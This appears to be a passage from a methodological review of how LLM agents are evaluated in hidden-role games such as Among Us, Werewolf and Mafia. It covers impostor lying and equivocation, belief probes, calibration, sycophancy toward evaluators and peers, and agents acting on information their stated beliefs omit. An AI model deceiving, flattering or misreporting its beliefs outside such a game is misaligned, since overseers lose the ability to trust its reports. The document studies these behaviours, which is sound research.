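The averages for the all-Claude games also don't add up. Nearly every checkable claim by an impostor should be either true or false, because the other two possible verdicts are rare. When Claude played the impostor against GPT-5.5's crew, 76.4% of its claims were true and 23.6% were false, for a total of 100%. In the all-Claude games, the figures are 38.8% and 11.2%, for a total of only 50%.

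Yuan and colleagues average the rates over games, so games in which the impostor made no checkable claim may count as zeros in both averages. Claude's crews show a similar shortfall against Gemini, with 52.0% of all their claims true but only 11.7% of their location and sighting claims false. If zeros cause the shortfall, Claude's low error rate in the table is partly an artefact. Leaving games without checkable claims out of the average would fix this.

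### What counts as support for an accusation

In an earlier version of their abstract, Yuan and colleagues called 53.5% of all accusations ungrounded. The latest version gives 11.5%. The earlier figure also counted accusations based on testimony as ungrounded, though some of these may have rested on justified trust.

The "directly observed" class is also broader than it sounds. An accusation qualifies if the accuser was able to see the target, was at the scene of the kill, or called the meeting. If Carol had pressed the emergency button for no reason and then accused Bob, the audit would have counted her accusation as directly observed. The 45.0% therefore includes accusations whose "evidence" was harmless or unrelated to the target.

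A stricter audit would measure how much the observation favours guilt. In the round with players A to F, the sighting of C near the body was four times as likely if C was the impostor than if C was not. Seeing C in the Cafeteria at the start of the round would be about equally likely either way, so it shouldn't count as evidence of guilt. A reference observer can make this distinction automatically.

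### Correcting agents before they speak

Yuan and colleagues leave the agents' errors in the game and count them afterwards. Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, tries to prevent the errors, because an agent that forgets where it was will play badly even if it is good at deceiving others or detecting deception. The paper's benchmark, AmongUs-X, puts five to seven players, including one or two impostors, on a map of 14 rooms. Players see only what happens in their own room. The impostors know one another and can move through vents that the crew can't use. The benchmark covers 21 models from seven families.

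#### Separate memories

In the simulator that Mirakhor started from, an agent could hear that Player 3 had used a vent and later claim to have seen it happen. AmongUs-X therefore gives each agent two memories. "Hard" memory contains the rooms it visited, the players it met there and any crime it witnessed. "Social" memory contains the meeting transcript, with every statement marked as unverified hearsay. Agents may claim to have been somewhere, or to have seen someone there, only if the room is in their hard memory.

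After each action, agents also fill in a fixed form of at most 80 words, with slots for their movements, suspicions and anything they witnessed. The rate of false claims was 7.8% with this full system, 59.8% for agents without memory and 64.5% for agents that wrote free-form notes, so free-form notes did not reduce false claims.

#### The speech validator

Before a speech reaches the other players, a program scores it by matching text patterns. Mentioning a kill the speaker witnessed adds 20 points, and claiming to have been in a room the speaker never visited subtracts 100. If the total is negative, the agent gets a note naming the rule it broke and has to try again, up to twice. If all three versions fail, the other players receive the highest-scoring one.

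| Share of meeting utterances | Validator off | Validator on |
|---|---|---|
| Crew: parroting | 24.9% | 8.4% |
| Crew: false claims | 26.3% | 7.8% |
| Crew: hearsay presented as first-hand | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| Impostors: deceptive alibi | 17.8% | 54.6% |

The fall in parroting is surprising because the scoring rules don't penalize it, and saying "I agree" can even earn a point. The size of both falls is also hard to explain. In games between different models, the validator demanded a new version on only about 6–9% of turns, so replacing those speeches could directly lower either rate by at most nine points. The models in the ablation may have needed correcting more often. Blocking a false claim also prevents later speakers from repeating it. Some of the fall in false claims is to be expected, since the validator blocks many of the statements counted as false.

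After a kill, the simulator picks an alibi for the impostor, and before each meeting it offers the model three lies that fit the map. The model chooses one and defends it, so the rise in deceptive alibis doesn't show that the impostors became more inventive.

#### The staged debate

Meetings have three stages. Players first report only facts, then compare accounts and answer questions, and finally say how they intend to vote. The simulator assigns each player a part based on the evidence that player has, such as Prosecutor for an eyewitness or Bystander for someone who saw nothing useful. When several players have the same part, it gives them different speaking styles to reduce repetition. But an "emotional" and an "analytical" player can still make the same baseless accusation in different words, so a test for parroting should compare claims as well as wording.

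Mirakhor's text and chart report different measures of how much the stages helped. According to the text, removing the stages lowered "ejection accuracy" from 76.2% to 54.5%. In the chart, the "ejection success rate" fell from 40.2% to 33.3% and the "skip rate" rose from 37.3% to 47.3%.

If both rates in the chart are shares of all meetings, the crew ejected somebody in 62.7% of meetings with the stages and 52.7% without them. The share of ejections that removed an impostor would then be

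40.2 / 62.7 ≈ 64% with the stages and 33.3 / 52.7 ≈ 63% without them.

On this reading, the staged debate made players more willing to eject someone but no better at choosing whom. This reading fits Mirakhor's comment that crews without the debate fail to commit to an ejection, but it doesn't fit the fall of more than 21 points in accuracy. Until the definitions are clear, the ablation is weak evidence that staging a debate improves judgement.

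### When the controls do the agent's reasoning

AmongUs-X also helps the listeners. When a player says "I was in Admin" at a particular time, the simulator checks the claim against the log. The other players then see it labelled as a lie or as confirmed, or they get no information. Mirakhor argues that such controls don't reveal hidden roles and only standardise the information agents have. That is a fair argument for checking an agent's memory of its own movements, but it is less convincing for the lie labels, because working out whose alibi is false is a large part of the game.

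The labels can also come close to revealing roles. With the validator on, 54.6% of impostors' utterances contained a deceptive alibi, while 7.8% of the crew's contained a false claim. If the simulator labelled all of these as lies, a label would be seven times as likely after an impostor's utterance as after a crew member's. In a five-player game with one impostor, a crew member initially gives each of the other four a probability of 1/4. A single label would raise the speaker's probability to

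(7 × 1/4) / (7 × 1/4 + 3 × 1/4) = 7/10.

The real effect is probably smaller, because the simulator can't check every false alibi. But an agent could still vote well by trusting the labels, without comparing anyone's account with its own memory. The labels may also help explain why the crew's privately stated suspicion of impostors was higher, on average, after meetings than before, whichever of the 21 models the impostors ran on.

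The validator hides errors in a similar way. If an agent claims to have seen Bob in a room the agent never entered, the validator flags the claim and the agent removes it. The transcript then makes the agent look more careful than it was.

An evaluator can avoid this by auditing each agent's first drafts while the other players hear only the corrected versions. An agent's faulty memory then doesn't mislead the meeting, but the mistake still counts against the agent. To measure the effect of the lie labels, the evaluator can switch them off in half of the games. If the agents vote much worse without the labels, they were depending on the simulator to find the liars.

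### Deception without a false claim

Checking facts against a log misses many kinds of deception. Milkowski (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, studied 1,100 games of Among Us between language models and found that they deceived mainly by equivocating and seldom told outright lies. They equivocated more under social pressure, though it rarely helped them win. QUACK's strategy notes similarly advise the impostor to mix real information with deliberate omissions. If an impostor lists three rooms it visited but leaves out the one with the body, the check marks all three claims as true.

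This weakens Yuan and colleagues' conclusion that impostors lie crudely. They measured sophistication as the share of an impostor's deceptive claims that were near misses, meaning claims about duration such as "I was there the whole time". That share averaged only 1.3%. The measure excludes omissions and evasive answers, which may be the most skilful deception in the game.

The audit can also count an error as a lie. Impostors presumably misremember things just as crew members do, so some of their false claims are probably honest mistakes.

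#### Asking speakers whether they are lying

*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) asks speakers directly about their intentions in a game of Werewolf with eight players, two of them werewolves. After every public statement, the speaker privately labels it as honest or deceptive and, if it is deceptive, classifies it as omission, distortion, misdirection or fabrication. The other players separately judge whether the statement was deceptive and rate their suspicion from 0 to 1. This gives the evaluator separate measures of how often agents deceive and how well they detect deception.

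However, the speakers' own labels are a poor standard of truth. Werewolves labelled 56 of their 74 statements (76%) deceptive, but ordinary villagers also labelled 107 of their 150 (71%) deceptive. Agarwal and colleagues explain that villagers often admitted to hedging or cautious omissions. If such caution counts as deception, the label hardly distinguishes liars from honest players.

Detection was also worse than the reported precision of 71–73% suggests. Precision is the share of "deceptive" verdicts that match the speaker's label, and speakers labelled 69.4% of all statements deceptive, so a player who called everything deceptive would have had almost the same precision. Of the 1,711 judgements by other players in the paper's counts, 972 (57%) matched the speaker's label. Calling every statement deceptive would have matched it in 72% of them.

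Other numbers in the paper conflict, so its design is more useful than these results. The abstract reports deceptive statements in 31% of werewolves' turns, but the table of roles gives 76%. The abstract also mentions 7,320 statements, while the results describe 324 and the workshop abstract gives 7,230. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that players flag fabrications more reliably than omissions, but their table shows the opposite, with 57.5% for omissions and 40.1% for fabrications. Players flagged even honest statements more often than fabrications, at 51.4%.

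QUACK's log and *WOLF*'s private labels would work better together. A false claim labeled honest is probably a mistake. If a true claim is labeled deceptive, the speaker may have left something out on purpose, and the evaluator can check the log for what it was. The label can still be wrong, but the evaluator no longer needs it to determine whether the statement was true.

### Supported claims that didn't decide the vote

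Suppose Dave accuses Bob, and Frank decides to go along with Dave. Frank then searches his memory for something to say and recalls seeing Bob walk into Security shortly before Eve died. He tells the meeting and votes for Bob. The audit marks the sighting as true and the accusation as directly observed, even though Frank would have voted for Bob without the sighting.

An agent can often find such a reason easily, because it has usually seen several players while moving around the map. The problem would get worse if developers trained agents to score well on the audit. Yuan and colleagues suggest training agents to make grounded statements, but an agent could raise its score by attaching a true, irrelevant sighting to every accusation. It could also make fewer checkable claims, so the evaluator should report how many each agent makes.

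A crew can eject a liar without having noticed the lie. In QUACK, the crew ejected the impostor after 75.2% of meetings in which the impostor made a checkable false claim. Yuan and colleagues call this the "lie detection rate", but the crew may have acted on a sighting or followed a confident speaker. Comparing this rate with the ejection rate after meetings in which the impostor told no such lie would better show whether the lies mattered.

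The evaluator can rerun the meeting with the sighting of Bob removed from Frank's memory, keeping Dave's accusation and all the other speeches before Frank's turn the same. If Frank still votes for Bob but gives another reason, the sighting probably didn't decide his vote.

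## Asking agents privately what they believe

A belief probe is a private question about an agent's current judgement, kept out of the conversation. For example, the evaluator can ask Frank whom he suspects before he speaks in the meeting. If he names Bob before Dave has accused anyone, he didn't get the idea from Dave.

### Questions that don't disturb the game

Answering a question about another player may lead an agent to start watching that player. MafiaScope, the Mafia testbed that Karpov and colleagues built, avoids this by copying everything the agent has seen so far, adding the question to the copy and recording the answer. The original agent continues the game without seeing the question or the answer.

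Agents are worth probing at three points. Answers given before anyone speaks show what the agent concluded from its own observations. Answers after each message show which message changed its mind, and the last answers before the vote can be checked against the vote. Probing after every message adds many requests, up to 126 for a single question with seven agents and 18 messages.

Karpov and colleagues searched 113,794 messages in the saved histories of 471 games for traces of the probes and found none. They also ran 240 games, half with probes and half without. Mafia won 84 of the 120 games with probes and 89 of the 120 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.565). The 95% confidence interval for the effect of probing runs from 15 percentage points fewer Mafia wins to seven points more, so these results alone can't rule out a moderate effect. The lack of traces is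 better evidence that the probes didn't affect play, because agents have no obvious way to react to questions they never see.

Mirakhor warns that an impostor may keep up its cover story even when questioned privately, so the crew's answers are safer to use.

### What a before-and-after difference shows

In the round with players A to F, A should give C a probability of 4/7 both before the meeting and after D's unsupported speech against E. If A's probability for E jumps from 1/7 to 1/2, the speech changed A's mind, but the jump doesn't show why. A may have responded to D's confident tone or assumed that D wouldn't accuse anyone without a reason.

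In *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured such changes one message at a time. They collected 1,224 messages in which one player suspected or accused another, taken from 200 Werewolf games between language models. They tested 40 configurations of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model read the game from a villager-side player's viewpoint and rated the accuser and the target from −3 (strongly village) to +3 (strongly wolf). After reading the message, it reported how far each rating had shifted.

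When the accuser was on the village's side, a hint of suspicion moved beliefs about the target 0.49 points towards "wolf", and an outright accusation moved them 0.98 points. An outright accusation sounds more forceful, but it also expresses more certainty, and players may make one only when they have better evidence. The larger shift could come from style, content or both. To separate them, the evaluator can show one copy of the agent the original message and another a neutral rewrite, then compare their answers.

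When a player they trusted accused someone, models moved about as far towards the accusation whether the accuser was secretly a wolf (0.96) or a villager (0.94). Yang and colleagues interpret this as models accepting accusations from trusted players without considering that those players may be deceptive. But the observing model can't see anyone's role, so even a careful observer would respond to both accusers in the same way if they had seemed equally trustworthy until then.

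Frontier models seem less credulous. In a preliminary test of six, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, an outright accusation by a wolf slightly lowered suspicion of the target and raised suspicion of the accuser by 0.50.

The way the models were asked about shifts could distort all of these figures. Each model saw its earlier rating when it reported the shift, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge may anchor the answer. Asking how far a belief has shifted also implies that it should have, although "no shift" was the most common reply. An evaluator can avoid both problems by asking for a new rating in a fresh copy, without showing the earlier one. The model may then reconsider the whole game, which adds noise, so each question needs to be asked several times.

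### Scoring the answers

Probabilities are more useful than a seven-point scale because the evaluator can score them against the true roles. In AmongUs-X, Mirakhor asks every living player, before the discussion and again just before the vote, how likely each other player is to be an impostor. The score for player *i* is the mean squared error:

C_i = (1 / (n − 1)) × Σ (b_i(j) − y_j)².

Here n is the number of players, b_i(j) is player *i*'s stated probability that player *j* is an impostor, and y_j is 1 if *j* is an impostor and 0 otherwise. The sum covers every player except *i*, and lower scores are better.

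Suppose C is guilty in A's round. The evidence-based beliefs, 0 for B, 4/7 for C and 1/7 each for D, E and F, score

(0² + (3/7)² + 3 × (1/7)²) / 5 ≈ 0.049.

Giving all five players 1/5 scores 0.16. The table also shows what happens when C is innocent, and the average over many such rounds.

| What A states | C guilty | C innocent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence-based beliefs | 0.049 | 0.220 | 0.122 |
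| 1/5 for everyone | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Certain it is C | 0 | 0.400 | 0.171 |
| Certain it is E, as D said | 0.400 | 0.267 | 0.343 |

Sound beliefs score worse than a uniform guess whenever C turns out to be innocent, but better over many rounds, so a single round is weak evidence about an agent. Being certain of C scores worse on average than the uniform guess, even though C is the most likely suspect. An agent gets its best expected score by stating exactly what it believes, without exaggerating its confidence.

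Mirakhor reports 1 − C_i as "detection skill", a scale that makes weak performance look good. The relevant baseline is an agent that gives every player the same probability, equal to the share of suspects who are impostors. The table compares this baseline with the average of all 21 models when each played against copies of itself. The baseline is calculated from the shares Mirakhor gives for the open-weight models' games.

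| Game | Models' detection skill | Same probability for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 4 crew, 1 impostor | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 5 crew, 1 impostor | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 4 crew, 2 impostors | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| 5 crew, 2 impostors | 0.78 | 0.78 |

With one impostor, the models closed about a quarter of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, but with two they did no better than the baseline. Mirakhor's conclusion that detection is "solved" is therefore much too strong.

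#### Calibration

An agent is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the players it considers 70% likely to be impostors are impostors. To measure this, Mirakhor sorted the predictions into 15 bands, compared the average stated probability in each band with the true share of impostors, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more predictions.

In games between different models, the average gap was only 0.005 to 0.018, and Mirakhor concludes that the stated beliefs are faithful. But impostors made up only 2% to 6% of the suspects in these data, so an agent that answered "0%" every time would also have had a gap of just 0.02 to 0.06. That share of impostors can't be right either. In games of five to seven players, it should be at least one in six, because a crew member always has at least one impostor among at most six others.

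The games in which each model played itself, where impostors made up about 29% of suspects, look more credible. The gap in these games ranged from 0.017 for GPT-5.4 Mini to 0.182 for Llama 3.1 8B. Mirakhor attributes the larger gaps to small samples, but the gap was still 0.145 across 32,609 pooled predictions from the largest set-up.

MafiaScope also found overconfidence. In 30 games played by a DeepSeek model, agents made 722 role guesses with a stated confidence of at least 80%. The mean confidence of these guesses was 89.6%, but only 61.4% were right. Some of the gap may come from guesses that got the side right but the role wrong, such as taking the Doctor for an ordinary villager. An evaluator who only wants to know whom agents distrust should score the side separately.

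#### Stated probabilities and token probabilities

Some models allow a second measurement. The evaluator asks "Is Bob the impostor?" and reads off the probability that the model assigns to each possible next token. If the various forms of "yes" add up to 0.45 and the forms of "no" to 0.15, the token probability that Bob is the impostor is

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75.

Mirakhor could compare stated probabilities with token probabilities only for the 11 open-weight models, since the other models' providers didn't release token probabilities. Over 78,838 pairs of answers, the two measures had a correlation of just 0.34. Stated probabilities clustered near 0 and 1, while token probabilities fell more often between 0.2 and 0.5.

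Token probabilities were less well calibrated than stated ones, although Mirakhor considers token probabilities closer to the model's internal judgement. When the open-weight models played themselves, the calibration gap was 0.20 to 0.42 for token probabilities and 0.06 to 0.18 for stated ones.

One possible reason is that a one-token answer leaves no room for reasoning. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) found that models' beliefs change meaningfully while they reason. If an agent reasons before it votes, the probe should also let it reason before it answers.

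### Deception and win-based ratings

The same probes can measure deception. Mirakhor defines an impostor's deceptive efficacy as the average fall in the crew's suspicion of it during a meeting. If three crew members put the probability that a player is an impostor at 0.30, 0.20 and 0.40 before the discussion and at 0.20 each afterwards, and the player is an impostor, its deceptive efficacy is (0.10 + 0 + 0.20) / 3 = 0.10.

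All 21 models had negative averages, from −0.167 to −0.005, when they played against themselves. The crew became more suspicious of impostors during meetings, and Mirakhor concludes that impostors won without deceiving anyone.

A negative deceptive efficacy score doesn't mean the impostor's speech failed. Crew members also share real evidence in meetings, and the simulator labels some false alibis as lies, so suspicion of the impostor would probably rise even if the impostor said nothing. Suppose it would have risen from 0.25 to 0.60, but a clever speech held it to 0.40. The speech worked, yet deceptive efficacy is −0.15 because suspicion still rose. Rerunning the meeting with the impostor silent would show how much its speech affected suspicion.

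AmongUs-X comprises 8,718 games, of which 6,798 set different models against each other. Mirakhor rated the 20 models in those games separately as crew and as impostors, based on the share of games they won in each role. Crew ratings correlated strongly with detection skill (0.81), but impostor ratings correlated only weakly with deceptive efficacy (0.22). Impostor ratings correlated better with a combined measure of survival and kills (0.47).

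The 0.81 correlation with detection depends heavily on how the ratings are calculated. The researchers ran only 74 of the 380 possible pairings, so some models faced weaker opponents than others. A Bradley–Terry rating, which adjusts for the strength of opponents, lowers that correlation to 0.44 but hardly changes the correlation with deception, which goes from 0.22 to 0.19. With only 20 models, a correlation of 0.22 is compatible with anything from a weak negative link to a fairly strong positive one. A high impostor rating is therefore poor evidence of skill at deception, but the data don't show that the two are unrelated.

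### When the answers can't be trusted

Karpov and colleagues tested whether agents answer consistently by asking for their top suspect five times at each of nine saved states. Of the 90 pairs of answers from the same state, 42 (46.7%) differed.

| Phase | Saved states | Pairs that disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Introductions | 4 | 30 of 40 |
| Night | 2 | 12 of 20 |
| Discussion | 1 | 0 of 10 |
| Voting | 2 | 0 of 20 |

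During introductions, agents have no evidence yet. Random guesses among six other players would disagree in 83% of pairs, close to the 75% observed. Agents also had to rank the players, so one with no suspicions still had to put someone first. In a different probe, where agents could answer "Unknown" about other players' roles, they did so 91.6% of the time in the opening round. Much of the disagreement is therefore probably due to agents having to invent a suspect. The perfect agreement later in the game is encouraging, but it comes from three saved states.

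Evaluators should let agents say they don't know, and should ask each question several times. If three of five answers name Bob before a speech and four of five name him afterwards, there is little reason to think the speech changed anything.

#### Leading questions

An evaluator who asks "Isn't Bob acting suspiciously?" reveals which answer they expect. If the agent says yes for that reason, it is being sycophantic towards the evaluator, and the question has created the belief it was meant to measure. Asking "Which players, if any, do you suspect?" reveals less about the expected answer.

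Even the question "Is Bob the impostor?" singles out Bob and may nudge the agent towards yes. To correct for this, the evaluator can ask a second copy of the agent the reverse question, "Is Bob a crew member?", and combine the two answers. If both answers are 60%, they add up to 120%, which is impossible if Bob must be one or the other. The second answer implies a 40% chance that Bob is the impostor, so the average is 50%, and the apparent suspicion came from a habit of saying yes. When the agent chooses from a list, the evaluator should also reverse the order of the options.

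Researchers can also measure sycophancy towards the evaluator directly, by telling one copy of the agent that the evaluator suspects Bob and another that the evaluator trusts him. Both prompts should add that the evaluator hasn't seen the game, because otherwise the agent could treat the evaluator's opinion as evidence. Any consistent difference between the answers is sycophancy. MafiaScope's published checks don't include a test like this, so they can't show how much its agents' reports depend on the questioner.

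Models differ in how sensitive they are to wording, so each needs its own wording test. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked four model configurations for the probability of a medical diagnosis, with and without a note that answers would be scored by squared error. The note changed GPT-5's and DeepSeek-R1's answers about as much as asking again did. It changed Llama 4 Scout's answers considerably more.

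#### Explanations

Asking an agent why it suspects someone is useful, but its answer may not be the real reason. Karpov and colleagues raise this as a limitation of their probes, citing a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues on unfaithful explanations.

In one of their Mafia games, two players, Logan and Finley, criticised a third, Gray. Another player, Bailey, then switched its top suspect from Logan to Gray. In a separate probe at the same point, Bailey still labelled Gray a villager, with 75% confidence. Bailey explained each answer and later voted for Gray. The two explanations seem incompatible as accounts of what decided that vote.

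As with Frank's sighting of Bob, the evaluator can remove whatever Bailey gives as its reason from a copy and ask again.

### Comparing beliefs with actions

A stated belief is of little use if it has no connection with what the agent does. In MafiaScope's 30 DeepSeek games, agents voted for the player they had just ranked as most suspicious in 176 of 204 cases (86.3%). Random choice would have matched 23.5% of the time.

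Agreement between an agent's private reports and its votes shows that the reports are relevant to the votes, but both can still be wrong. GPT-4o mini's votes matched its reports in 452 of 456 cases, but its high-confidence role guesses were right only 49% of the time. In one mismatch, Gray privately labelled Logan as Mafia and Bailey as a villager, then voted for Bailey.

In a broader comparison, Smolin and Wilder asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas, including Werewolf. Some questions asked how likely it was that a player was the werewolf. Others asked for a decision, such as whether to vote the player out if this were the last round, or whether to accept a bet. The researchers assumed that all of a model's answers about a case depended on a single hidden number, its degree of belief. They estimated this number from some of the answers and used it to predict the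 rest.

For the most capable models, the predictions put two cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Weaker models were much less predictable. Smolin and Wilder also found that stated probabilities were fairly good measures of the hidden number, especially for strong models, which supports using simple probes.

Yamin and colleagues looked for information that agents act on but don't report. In some rounds, for example, Carol might say that Bob is 40% likely to be the impostor. If her report includes everything she has picked up about his guilt, then across all these rounds she should vote for him equally often whether or not he is guilty. If she votes for him more often when he is guilty, she is using information that she left out of her report.

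In the medical cases, all 16 combinations of model and dataset showed some leftover information. The amount was small for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, where knowing the model's decision as well as its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by about 5% to 6% on average, compared with 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Yamin and colleagues note that passing the test wouldn't rule out deliberate misreporting.

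#### When the belief belongs to a program

*Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* reports a far lower match between belief and action. In its Werewolf games, the beliefs came from a separate rule-based program, which gave the agents a summary of them. The agents' actions agreed with the program's top suspect only about 21% of the time. This figure measures how often the agents followed the program's advice, since nobody asked them what they believed.

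The figure also combines the two sides. Werewolves already know who the other werewolves are and rarely want to target them. The match was 37% when only the good side received the summaries and 9% when only the werewolves did. When only the good side received them, the program's top suspect was a werewolf 49% of the time, compared with about 38% for a random pick, so ignoring it often did little harm.

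The paper distinguishes three reasons an agent might depart from the program's recommendation. A villager who ignores strong evidence makes a harmful mistake. A villager who has noticed something in the conversation that the program missed may be right to disagree. A werewolf may vote against a partner to look innocent. The researchers have not yet classified their cases on a large scale, so nobody knows how common each reason is. Telling agents more forcefully to follow the program raised the rate at which they matched its recommendation only from 25% to 28%, with no clear effect on who won.

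The summaries seemed to affect the games. The good side won 39% of games when every agent received them and 20.5% when none did. Oddly, giving them only to the werewolves helped the good side more than giving them only to the good side (31% against 25%). Something other than the information in the summaries may be the cause, and a test with shuffled beliefs would help to check this. Either way, the result is a good reason to keep an evaluator's probes out of the agents' histories.

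#### Replaying a decision

When an agent's vote doesn't match its stated belief, the evaluator can return to the saved state and test alternatives. Karpov and colleagues did this at 11 voting decisions. For each, they generated 500 possible replacements for the voter's speech, chose 19 varied ones, added the original, and continued the game once from each of the 20. The villagers won nine of the 160 continuations from eight decisions in which the voter had originally picked an innocent player, and 17 of the 60 from three decisions chosen at random.

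These replays changed the wording and the vote together, so they do not isolate the effect of style. If a new speech led to a villager win, that may have been because its speaker voted for somebody else. Each version also had only one continuation, so the results could be due to luck. The villagers lost all 11 games that continued from the original speeches, but if their chance of winning had been the same as with the replacements, they would still have lost all 11 about one time in five.

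To test the effect of style, researchers could replay a game with only the tone of a speech changed, running each version many times. Privately asking the listeners what they believe before and after the speech would show whether the new tone changed their beliefs, even in games where it didn't change the winner.

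## Telling justified agreement from deference

An agent that hears several players accuse the same suspect must work out how much evidence their agreement adds. In the round with players A to F, A's own observations gave E a 1/7 probability of being the impostor, which is odds of 1 to 6. Suppose B, D and F each report seeing E do something suspicious, and each report is twice as likely if E is the impostor as if E is innocent. If the three reports are independent, each one doubles the odds. They rise to 8 to 6, and E's probability becomes 8/14, or about 57%. If D and F are repeating what B told them, A has only one report, so the odds rise to 2 to 6 and E's probability should be 2/8, or 25%. An agent that reaches 57% in both cases is treating repeated claims as independent evidence.

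A fair test has to show the agent where each claim came from. In one version D describes what D saw, and in the other D says "B told me." In the version where D and F repeat B's claim, the evaluator should also place them where they couldn't have seen E. Otherwise, the fact that they repeat the claim would be weak evidence that they had seen nothing to contradict it.

Real meetings are often less clear, because players name a suspect without saying why. Suppose that such a player copies the previous speaker half the time. Otherwise the player relies on private observations, and names E 60% of the time if E is guilty and 30% if not. After B has named E, hearing D do so too multiplies the odds by

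(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 1.23.

If D and F both speak this way after B's sighting, E's probability should rise to about 34%. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) illustrates the same range with Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the paper to check it. Two papers that rely on one wire report are better evidence than two copies of the same paper, but weaker evidence than two papers with their own reporters.

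Agreement between reports can also be stronger evidence than the reports considered separately. Two liars are unlikely to invent the same odd story independently, as *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) points out in discussing court evidence. But when players speak in turn, the second could copy the first. To create cases of independent agreement, the evaluator has to collect written reports before anyone talks.

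*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found signs that most models respond to some kinds of dependence between sources. But a message's claimed source also affected how much weight the models gave it, even when nothing confirmed the claim. A player who repeats someone else's report and falsely says "I saw it myself" might therefore be counted as a second witness.

### Debate, revision and unrelated reasoning

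An agent may change its mind after a discussion only because it had another chance to think. *The Cost of Consensus* separates this effect from the influence of peers. Ten copies of one model each answer a question three times, and the most common final answer becomes the team's. In the debate condition, each copy sees the other nine copies' previous answers, stated confidence and shortened reasoning before it answers again. In the revision condition, it sees only its own previous answer. A third condition replaces the peers' reasoning with reasoning about unrelated problems.

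The table gives accuracy on GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with large numbers, and MMLU-Hard, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in subjects such as physics and accounting.

| Benchmark and model | One agent, one answer | Peer debate | Revision alone | Unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
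| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

Comparing revision alone with a single answer shows how much extra attempts and a ten-way vote help without any contact between agents. Comparing debate with revision alone shows what the peers' messages add. Comparing debate with unrelated reasoning shows whether the messages' relevance to the question matters, or whether any long text would have the same effect.

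Revision alone beat debate in all six rows, although the two gaps for Llama could be due to chance. Qwen rose from 25.6% with a single answer to 58.8% with debate, but it did slightly better when it revised without any discussion. Comparing debate only with a single answer would therefore have wrongly credited discussion with the gain.

Unrelated reasoning is an imperfect placebo. It is competent work on a similar problem, so it may remind the agent of a useful method or the required format. Qwen scored highest on GSM-Hard in this condition. The prompts were also shorter than in debate, by about 30% for Qwen on GSM-Hard, and an agent can easily dismiss a solution to a different problem. In a game, a closer placebo would be statements of the same length about the same round that reveal nothing about who is guilty, such as which tasks each player finished.

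Many of Ministral's debate answers on GSM-Hard were probably cut off before the agents stated them. This weakens what looks like the strongest evidence of harm from peers, that Ministral's agents abandoned 70% of their correct answers during debate. The researchers capped each reply at 350 tokens on this benchmark, and the final answer came at the end of the reply. The reported output works out to about 338 tokens per agent in debate, close to the cap, compared with 253 in revision alone. The researchers found the same problem on MMLU-Hard and raised the cap there to 1,024 tokens.

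#### What the 85.5% counts

The paper's "modal sycophancy" rate is the probability that an agent adopts the majority's previous answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. It reached 85.5% for Qwen on MMLU-Hard. Ranking the six combinations of model and benchmark by this rate gives almost exactly the same order as ranking them by final agreement, so the rate probably includes agents that held the majority answer from the start.

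Copies of one model tend to agree even without interacting. On MMLU-Hard, an average of 81.7% of Qwen's agents gave the same answer after revising alone, compared with 90.1% after debate. The difference of about eight points is a better estimate of debate's effect than the 90.1% figure. A preliminary run with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model gave a rate of 95.4%, and the paper suggests that sycophancy grows with scale. But copies of a better model would also agree more often because more of them would be right.

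These results provide little evidence about social judgement, because every agent had the same question and its peers knew nothing that it couldn't work out for itself. In a hidden-role game, other players have seen what happened in other rooms, so an agent that only revises its own view would ignore most of the evidence.

### Tests in which the suggestion is always wrong

Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni (2025), in *PARROT*, asked models each of 1,302 multiple-choice questions twice, once with a neutral prompt and once with a confident claim from an expert, such as an experienced physician, that a particular wrong option was correct. The follow rate, which is the share of questions on which a model gave the expert's answer when the prompt included the claim, ranged from 4% for GPT-5 to 94% for a small Qwen model.

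A model "follows" the expert under this definition even if it gave the same wrong answer to the neutral prompt. Readers can use the detailed counts to separate the two cases.

| Model | Gave the expert's answer | Had already given it | Switched to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1,045 (80.3%) | 125 | 920 (70.7%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 140 (10.8%) | 44 | 96 (7.4%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 133 (10.2%) | 83 | 50 (3.8%) |
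| GPT-5 | 47 (3.6%) | 35 | 12 (0.9%) |

GPT-5 got 101 of the neutral questions wrong. Each had three wrong options, so an expert who picked a wrong option at random would match GPT-5's error about 34 times, and 35 matches is consistent with coincidence. Correcting for chance matches matters less for GPT-4, which did switch its answer on most questions. The correction also separates Claude Sonnet 4.5 from GPT-4.1, even though their follow rates are almost equal.

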